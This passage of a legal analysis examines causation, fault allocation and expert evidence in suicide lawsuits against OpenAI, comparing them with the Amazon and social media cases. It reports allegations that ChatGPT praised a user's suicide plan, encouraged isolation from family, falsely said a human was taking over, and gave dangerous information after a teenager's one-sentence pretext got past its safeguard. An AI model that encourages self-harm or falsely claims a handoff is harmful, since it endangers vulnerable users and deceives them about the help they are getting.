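- the defendant's wrong produced a mental illness and, with it, an impulse the person couldn't control
- the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, as a psychiatric hospital or a jail does
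- the defendant meant to cause serious suffering
- the suicide was foreseeable, which some courts now treat as enough if the defendant already owed the person a duty of care

The main California authority on impulse and intent is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A widow alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband until he killed himself. The Court of Appeal let her sue, holding that someone who intends to cause serious mental distress is liable if that distress is a substantial factor in the suicide, whether or not the person could control the impulse. The court described a narrower rule for carelessness, under which the victim's act breaks the chain if he understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself.

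The second half of *Tate* favors OpenAI. Bergman told Focal News that the companies had made "deliberate design decisions," but *Tate* requires that the defendant intended the suffering itself. Nothing in the complaints comes close to showing that OpenAI wanted its users to suffer. Most of the families would therefore need the uncontrollable impulse exception, at least for their negligence claims.

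Zane Shamblin's long hesitation on the last night helps his parents prove factual cause, but it's also evidence that he could still control what he did, which a defendant would want to show under *Tate*. Ceccanti's widow's account of delusion and hospital care fits the exception fairly well, but factual cause is harder for her to prove because her husband had stopped using ChatGPT before he died.

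The Shamblins can argue that *Tate* didn't involve a defective product, and a court might decline to extend its negligence rule to strict liability. They can also argue that the 1960 rule draws too sharp a line between people who can control themselves and people who can't. A suicidal person may be able to wait, and even to change his mind, but be far less able to resist encouragement than when he is well. That seems to describe a crisis better than either of *Tate*'s categories, though a trial judge may feel bound by the precedent.

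OpenAI's best authority on special duties is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, killed himself after pastors at his church had counseled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court refused to impose that duty on counselors who weren't therapists. It held that knowing someone is in danger doesn't by itself create a duty to protect him. OpenAI can argue that if a pastor counseling a suicidal man has no such duty, a software company has none either.

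The families would answer that *Nally* was about failing to help, while they accuse OpenAI of making things worse. A manufacturer already owes its users a duty not to sell them a dangerous product. Nally had seen several doctors in his last weeks with the pastors' encouragement, whereas ChatGPT allegedly praised Shamblin for avoiding his family. The Shamblins can also argue that OpenAI promised protection through the false messages about a human taking over and didn't provide it. That promise may have created a duty even if none existed at the start.

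*(The same idea underlies Michael Lines's claim of negligent undertaking.)*

OpenAI could cite *McCollum v. CBS* (1988) to argue that a user's suicide wasn't foreseeable. The parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music sued him and his record company. A California appeals court held that the suicide wasn't a foreseeable result of the recordings and that the First Amendment protected them. But Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier for the general public and knew nothing about this listener, while ChatGPT was replying to one person who had said he intended to die. OpenAI would also struggle to call a user's suicide extraordinary, given its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Tech Justice Law Project's page about Joshua Enneking's case calls deaths like his "foreseeable consequences of deploying inadequately tested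 AI products at scale."

The result could differ in other states. In *Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016), a malpractice case, Florida's Supreme Court held that a doctor had no duty to prevent an outpatient's suicide but did have a duty to treat her competently. The court left the foreseeability of her death to the jury. That reasoning would have helped Garcia if a court had accepted that an app maker's ordinary duty of care works like the doctor's duty to treat competently.

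Under a Texas statute, suicide is a complete defense if it was the sole cause of the harm, but not if the defendant's failure to meet a legal standard helped cause it. Families still have to prove that causal link. In *Providence Health Center v. Dowell* (2008), the Texas Supreme Court threw out a verdict against an emergency room that had released a suicidal man shortly before his death, partly because nothing showed that he would have agreed to stay.

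### The Washington decision on Amazon

The most important recent ruling on the suicide rule comes from Washington State. The families of four people aged 17 to 27 who died by suicide sued Amazon for selling the product all four had used. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Amazon Could Be Liable for Selling Product Used to Commit Suicide* (2026) reproduces parts of the opinion. Bergman did not bring these suits.

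The trial judges refused Amazon's requests for dismissal, but the Washington Court of Appeals reversed their decisions in 2024. It held that sellers have no duty to guard against intentional misuse and that suicide breaks the chain of causation. It followed a precedent nearly a century old, according to the law firm Dechert (2024). The legal guide Enjuris reports that the court recognized exceptions for special relationships and for a suicide that the defendant's conduct had made involuntary, but found that neither applied.

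In February 2026 the Washington Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, where the families had claimed negligence under the state's product liability statute. *Can Amazon Be Held Liable* summarizes the ruling as holding that suicide is not automatically a superseding cause at the pleading stage. The families can now try to prove their case. Courthouse News Service (2026) reported that the decision also allows a similar case before the federal appeals court for the western states to proceed.

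*Scott* gives Bergman's clients limited help. It interprets Washington law, so a California judge may follow or ignore it. The court didn't find that Amazon caused any of the deaths. It also ruled on a seller's negligence, so the decision doesn't settle how suicide affects a claim that a chatbot's design was defective.

On the facts, the chatbot suits are stronger than the Amazon suits in one respect. Amazon can argue that its customers had decided to die before they ordered anything. In *McCarthy v. Amazon*, a similar federal case that Dechert describes, the judge found that a missing warning couldn't have caused the deaths, because the label already disclosed the danger and the buyers wanted the product because it was dangerous. Shamblin came to ChatGPT for help with coursework, and his parents allege that it helped form his intention to die. They therefore have a better answer to the argument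 that he knowingly chose the danger.

Bergman's suits have a weaker physical link to the deaths than the Amazon suits, because Amazon delivered the product that killed its customers, while in most of Bergman's cases the jury has to infer what effect the chatbot's words had. Lacey's and Enneking's families are closer to the Amazon plaintiffs, since they allege that ChatGPT gave practical information.

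### Misuse and shared fault

OpenAI's misuse defense is hard to prove in California. Under jury instruction No. 1245, the company must show that the misuse was so extraordinary that OpenAI could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should count as the sole cause of the harm. It is hardly extraordinary for a user to confide in a product that has a humanlike manner and remembers intimate details.

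The argument is a little stronger where a user got around a safeguard. Lacey allegedly got his answer by giving an innocent reason for a dangerous question. OpenAI could argue that he deceived its product, and his father could reply that teenagers lie and that a safeguard is poor if any teenager can defeat it with one sentence. The father's reply seems stronger, unless OpenAI can show that no practical design would have caught the lie without refusing many harmless questions.

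A user's breach of the terms of service adds little to the defense's argument about causation. A company can write a rule against discussing self-harm and still know that many users will break it. The defense faces a further difficulty in Lacey and Raine, because California lets minors, or their representatives after death, cancel most contracts.

Misuse that falls short of a complete defense can still reduce an award. California courts compare the fault of everyone involved, and since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) they have done so in strict liability cases too. Suppose a jury values the losses of Owen's sister at $2 million, with $500,000 for lost financial support and $1.5 million for lost companionship. It assigns 60 percent of the fault to the chatbot company, 30 percent to Owen and 10 percent to a clinic that turned him away.

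| Loss | Jury's figure | What the company could have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Financial support | $500,000 | $350,000 (everything except Owen's 30 percent) |
| Companionship | $1,500,000 | $900,000 (its own 60 percent) |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,250,000 |

The two lines differ because California lets a plaintiff collect the clinic's share of the financial loss from the company, but not its share of the loss of companionship. This gives OpenAI a reason to blame others even when it can't avoid liability. In Ceccanti's case, it could blame the behavioral health center that released him within hours. It could also blame parents for missing the signs, though jurors may resent that.

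Owen's depression gets no percentage of fault, because an illness can't be at fault. The company has to argue that Owen himself behaved unreasonably. A minor like Lacey is compared with a reasonable person of the same age.

If the jury had instead assigned 60 percent of the fault to Owen and 40 percent to the company, his sister would still recover $800,000 in California. She would get nothing in Florida or Texas, because both generally bar recovery when the injured person bears more than half the fault.

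Some courts refuse to count a suicide as the victim's fault when the defendant's job was to prevent it. In *P.W. v. Children's Hospital Colorado* (2016), Colorado's Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't blame a teenager for harming himself after it had admitted him to a secure unit because he was suicidal. A chatbot company doesn't take custody of anyone, so the comparison is loose. It is closest in Shamblin's case, because ChatGPT told him that a trained person was taking over.

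## Can it be proven at trial that the design caused the death?

Several legal commentators expect causation to decide these suits. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, thinks the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and heavily on the facts. James Gatto, a technology lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, also expects results to vary with the company's safeguards and the user's own part in what happened.

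In Techdirt's *Human Problems*, four law professors, Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye, Michael Goodyear and Jess Miers, make the fullest argument against the families. They say that suicide has no single cause and point to Sewell Setzer's anxiety, depression, lost sleep and withdrawal from teachers and peers. They concede that a chatbot might sometimes be a factual cause, meaning that the death would not have happened without it. But they expect most claims to fail on proximate cause, because chatbots are general-purpose tools and their link to a suicide is usually too remote. They add that research on heavy technology use and suicidal thoughts has found an association but no direct causal link.

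Their point about multiple causes matters little in California, where a substantial factor need not be the only cause. They are right that nobody can know for sure why Setzer died, but a jury only has to find his mother's account more likely than not. The remoteness argument is weak in Zane Shamblin's case because he had told ChatGPT what he intended. The lack of research is a more serious problem for the families.

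Other skeptics doubt that a family can prove that a chatbot caused one person's death. *Algorithmic Harm and Generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm WSHB, says plaintiffs must show that the output was a proximate cause of the harm and did not merely coincide with the user's mental condition. John Wihbey, a media professor quoted in Northeastern Global News' *Can an AI chatbot be held liable in cases of death?* (2026), says he would be surprised by a run of plaintiffs' victories like those against tobacco companies.

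Bergman's theory is that encouragement overcomes a person's instinct for self-preservation. He told Hepburn, in *California Jury Finds Meta and Google Liable in Social Media Addiction Case*, that his firm had seen "so many cases" of this. Those cases came to his firm because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often chatbots do harm. In *Suicides and Delusions* (Burg, 2025), he compares offering a chatbot to a lonely person with recommending heroin to someone who has an addiction. With this comparison, he concedes that the user was already vulnerable, but he also explains why a product most people use safely might badly hurt a few.

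Bergman also told Hepburn that a chatbot that only provides information is unlikely to cause severe mental health harm. OpenAI could quote that remark in Amaurie Lacey's case, where the most important allegation is that the chatbot gave him information. His father could answer that the remark is about causing mental health harm, whereas the information gave a boy who was already suicidal the means to act.

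OpenAI could win on free speech grounds even if a family fully proved causation. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told Bloomberg Government (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, 2025) that juries shouldn't impose liability for works that lead only a tiny fraction of the audience to harmful acts. His argument is about what the law should tolerate and doesn't rebut causation, because a product can cause a death even if it harms very few of its users.

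### Can anyone trace a reply to the design?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT's model on a vast amount of text, adjusted it with further training and gave it instructions. The model then computed each reply to Shamblin without anyone at OpenAI writing it. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the usual design defect analysis may not fit such a system, because no one can link a given reply to specific programming. It cites Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers can't explain in any detail why such a system picks one word over another. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* says plaintiffs need proof that a specific AI decision caused the harm, and that a system can change after its release.

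Bergman has helped the defense a little on causation. While arguing that chatbot output isn't protected speech, he told Bloomberg Government that developers design a chatbot with some rough parameters and then "it's on its own." OpenAI could reply that if the chatbot was on its own, its words didn't come from the design. But the families could answer, with good reason, that releasing a product that behaves unpredictably toward suicidal people, with no reliable way to stop it, is itself a design decision.

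They also don't need to explain the model's inner workings. People knew that some drugs caused birth defects long before anyone knew how. What matters is whether changing the design changes the behavior, and an expert could test that using Shamblin's saved conversations:

1. Choose a point in the conversation and give the original model everything up to that point.
2. Collect 1,000 replies, because the same model can answer the same message in different ways.
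3. Repeat the test with one part of the design changed, such as the training that rewarded flattery.
4. Count the replies in each set that encourage suicide.

Suppose 400 of the original model's replies encourage suicide and 20 of the modified model's do. (These numbers are invented.) The expert could then say that the design choice made such a reply 20 times as likely, without knowing why the model produced any particular word.

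Shamblin would have answered a different reply differently, so the recorded conversation soon stops being useful for the test. The expert would also need the exact version of GPT-4o that Shamblin used, along with its memory and settings. Because GPT-4o is no longer on the market, the families would probably need a court order to get it. Even a perfect test would show only what the chatbot would have said, and the jury would still have to decide what Shamblin would have done.

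Published work suggests this kind of testing is practical. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) ran eight language models through 16 scripted conversations in which a user becomes increasingly delusional. On average, the models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one, but some did much better than others. That variation helps the families because it suggests developers can influence this behavior. OpenAI has blamed a training choice for some of the sycophancy in its April 2025 update.

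Some safeguards avoid the tracing problem. A separate program that detects suicidal messages and ends the session works the same way regardless of what the model was about to write. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the main dispute will be over discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, and that plaintiffs will seek internal safety evaluations and records of known risks. If those records show that OpenAI tested a safeguard and left it out, they would be better evidence than anything an outside expert could reconstruct.

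### Would a safer design have prevented the death?

California law is fairly favorable to plaintiffs on the question of safer designs. Under its risk-benefit test, once a plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Under its other test, a plaintiff can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Neither test strictly requires the family to present a safer alternative. But a jury can hardly decide whether the design made a difference without comparing it with another, so families will probably present one anyway. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Law360, 2026), by defense lawyers at Arnold & Porter, lists feasible alternative design alongside causation as principles that still limit these claims.

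Bergman's preferred alternative is to turn the chatbot off, which he compares to an app locking a person out after several wrong passwords. Speaking to Burg, he also compared it to ChatGPT's refusals of copyrighted material, as the Shamblins did. He's right that OpenAI can enforce a refusal, but a request for song lyrics is much easier to recognize than suicidal intent, and refusing it doesn't affect whether anyone lives.

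Hepburn, who edits a publication about crisis care and has tested several chatbots, raised this difficulty with Bergman. She found that Character.AI stopped the conversation when it detected certain keywords, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave crisis resources and let the user continue. All of them had trouble telling frustration from real distress when a person spoke indirectly. Bergman answered, "if you can't get it right, don't do it at all." That is a coherent view of what companies should do, but it's awkward as trial testimony because OpenAI could treat it as an admission that no one knows how to build the safer version.

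OpenAI could also argue that cutting off a person in crisis at 3 a.m. might make things worse. Bergman thinks a person who keeps talking to the chatbot stays isolated even if some of the replies are supportive. Either could be right, perhaps depending on the person. The uncertainty matters less in Shamblin's case, because he stated his intention clearly and ChatGPT did much worse than continue the conversation. His parents can compare the actual conversation with one in which ChatGPT refused to praise his plan and repeatedly urged him to call someone. That seems more likely to have helped him than ending the conversation.

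### Can chatbots cause this kind of harm at all?

The main experiments from 2025 support weaker claims than the assertion in Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now*, which favors product liability suits, that studies "confirm addiction and worsening depression."

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, either in text or in one of two voices. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomly assigned the version and the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so the heavy users may have been lonelier for other reasons. The study is still awkward for OpenAI because some of the company's staff worked on it.

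In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. They report that the chatbots handled the least and most dangerous questions much as clinicians would want but were inconsistent with those in between. They asked each question on its own, so the study offers little evidence about long conversations like Shamblin's. They also did not measure how the answers affected anyone.

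OpenAI's experts will probably cite evidence that chatbots can help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, about half of whom were given a chatbot called Therabot. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than among those on the waiting list. But the researchers built Therabot for therapy and supervised its use, so families could cite the same trial to show that a safer design is possible.

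None of these experiments counted suicides, and one that did would be extremely difficult to run. If the true rate rose from 10 to 15 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need close to 800,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would also be unethical. A large study of existing users is more realistic, and OpenAI has enough users for one, but researchers would have to link users' chats to death records and adjust for how ill each person already was.

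### How judges screen the experts

A judge decides which experts the jury may hear. The best guide to how a San Francisco judge might rule is a September 2025 decision in *Social Media Cases* by Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court, who oversees California's social media suits. She applied *Sargon* (2012), in which the California Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude opinions that are speculative or that rest on unreliable material or unsupported reasoning. Judges may not exclude an opinion merely because they find the other side's expert more convincing.

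Two later appeals show how much leeway that allows. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed his father's lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work. The trial judge excluded his experts because no study had linked the two, but the appeals court reversed, partly because "the first several victims of a new toxic tort" shouldn't lose merely because the science is unfinished. In the *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), another appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who relied on one trial of a diabetes drug. The expert admitted that the link to harm in that trial might be due to chance, and ignored human studies that found no such link.

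*Garner* helps Bergman's clients a lot by letting an expert combine different kinds of evidence when no study answers the exact question. The usual method is a Bradford Hill analysis, which weighs nine factors to judge whether an association is causal. For chatbots, the evidence is probably best on plausibility and on experiments about related effects, such as sycophancy making people surer of themselves. It is much weaker on the strength of any association with suicide and the consistency of findings across studies. An expert who admits those gaps has a reasonable chance of being allowed to testify, but treating loneliness scores as proof about suicide would make the expert look more like the one in *Onglyza*.

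Federal courts can be stricter. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required the party offering an expert to show that the opinion is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and a reliable application of reliable methods. Kuhl declined to follow a federal acetaminophen case in which the judge excluded experts who had analyzed autism, ADHD and other disorders together, noting that the plaintiffs before her claimed a wide range of mental harm. Bergman's firm has described its clients' injuries in similarly broad terms, so its experts would be safer analyzing suicide and delusion separately, especially in federal court.

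Kuhl let 10 of the 11 experts on general causation testify (Bronstad, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*, 2025). She held that these experts need not address any individual plaintiff's case, and noted that juries can award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. A defense lawyer later argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of a physical injury (Bloomberg Government, *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*, 2025). A family suing over a suicide would be unwise to rely on lay witnesses alone.

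### What risk figures and chat logs can prove

The numbers in this illustration are invented. In the earlier example of Owen, a flattering chatbot multiplied the risk of suicide by 1.5, so the flattery caused one third of the suicides among its users. If it multiplied the risk by 3, the share would be two thirds, enough for his sister to win on the statistics alone.

The logs could help her even if the multiplier is only 1.5. Suppose that all the extra deaths occur among the 10 percent of users whom the chatbot actively encouraged, and that Owen's logs show he was one of them. The last two rows of the table show the result under different assumptions about how ill those users were to begin with.

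| Group | Deaths with a cautious chatbot | Deaths with a flattering one | Share due to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 users, risk multiplied by 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 33% |
| 100,000 users, risk multiplied by 3 | 10 | 30 | 67% |
| 10,000 encouraged users from the first row, if their starting risk was average | 1 | 6 | 83% |
| The same 10,000, if their starting risk was four times the average | 4 | 9 | 56% |

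Unlike an average risk figure, chat logs show what Owen himself said before and after each reply, and whether his plans changed. But the last row shows that his being in the encouraged group may prove less than it seems to. People who are encouraged to die have often already raised the subject, so they may have been at much higher risk from the start. If their starting risk was higher still, the share would fall below half.

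Logs also can't show what Owen would have written to a different chatbot, and they leave out most of his life outside the chats. A man may tell a chatbot about his debts but not his drinking. His sister, his doctor and his medical records would have to fill in much of that, and OpenAI's lawyers would question his sister and doctor about it.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The closest test at trial so far is a social media case. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley. Mark Lanier led the case at trial. *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Bergman was one of her lawyers and that his colleague Laura Marquez-Garrett was counsel of record. The case was a bellwether, a test case meant to help the parties value about 2,000 related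 suits.

Kaley started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Her lawyers said endless feeds, autoplay and notifications got her hooked. The jurors were told to ignore what the posts and videos contained, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields websites from liability for what other people post.

In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors answered yes to the question "Was Meta's negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?" and to the same question about Meta's failure to warn. The form didn't require them to identify which feature had harmed her, or what the harm was. The Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Hits Meta and YouTube with $3 Million Compensatory Verdict* says the jurors found the platforms a substantial factor in her depression and suicidal thoughts, which is more specific than the question on the form. If the San Francisco court used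 a similar form, jurors wouldn't have to agree on whether memory, flattery or a missing cutoff caused the harm.

Meta's defense resembled the one OpenAI has outlined in Raine's case. Meta argued that Kaley's troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the companies also insisted there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos. The jury nonetheless found both companies liable after more than 40 hours of deliberation, so a troubled history doesn't necessarily defeat causation under California's test.

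Jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to Google. In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. She found "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features had caused Kaley's harms regardless of the content she saw, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. That standard is met if a reasonable jury could have reached the result, so her ruling doesn't mean she would have reached it herself. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and Google said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

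The second Los Angeles test case never reached a verdict. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). The law professor Brian Downing expects similar outcomes in chatbot cases. He argues that without the immunity platforms have long had, companies must spend far more to win, so many of the cases may end in secret settlements.

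### How a suicide case against a chatbot differs

Kaley survived and told the jury about her life, but Shamblin's parents can offer only his messages and the memories of people who knew him. They also have to address his own act in taking his life, an issue Kaley's lawyers never faced. And Kaley's jury didn't have to decide whether she would have lived if one evening had gone differently, because her injury built up over years of heavy use.

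Her experts could draw on many years of research about social media and young people. Bergman's experts have far less research on chatbots to draw on, and research on adolescents would help them less because most of his November 2025 suits concern adults.

Design is also harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in a social media feed. An endless feed works the same way whatever it shows, but a chatbot's flattery exists only in what it writes. Meta argued after the trial that Kaley was addicted to other people's content rather than its platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. OpenAI can't easily make that argument, because no third party wrote ChatGPT's replies. Bergman made the same point to Hepburn, and added that social media competes for attention while chatbots form emotional bonds.

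Kaley's jury had to infer how thousands of hours of scrolling affected her. The chatbot families have chat logs, so Shamblin's jury can read what he told ChatGPT on his last night and how it replied.
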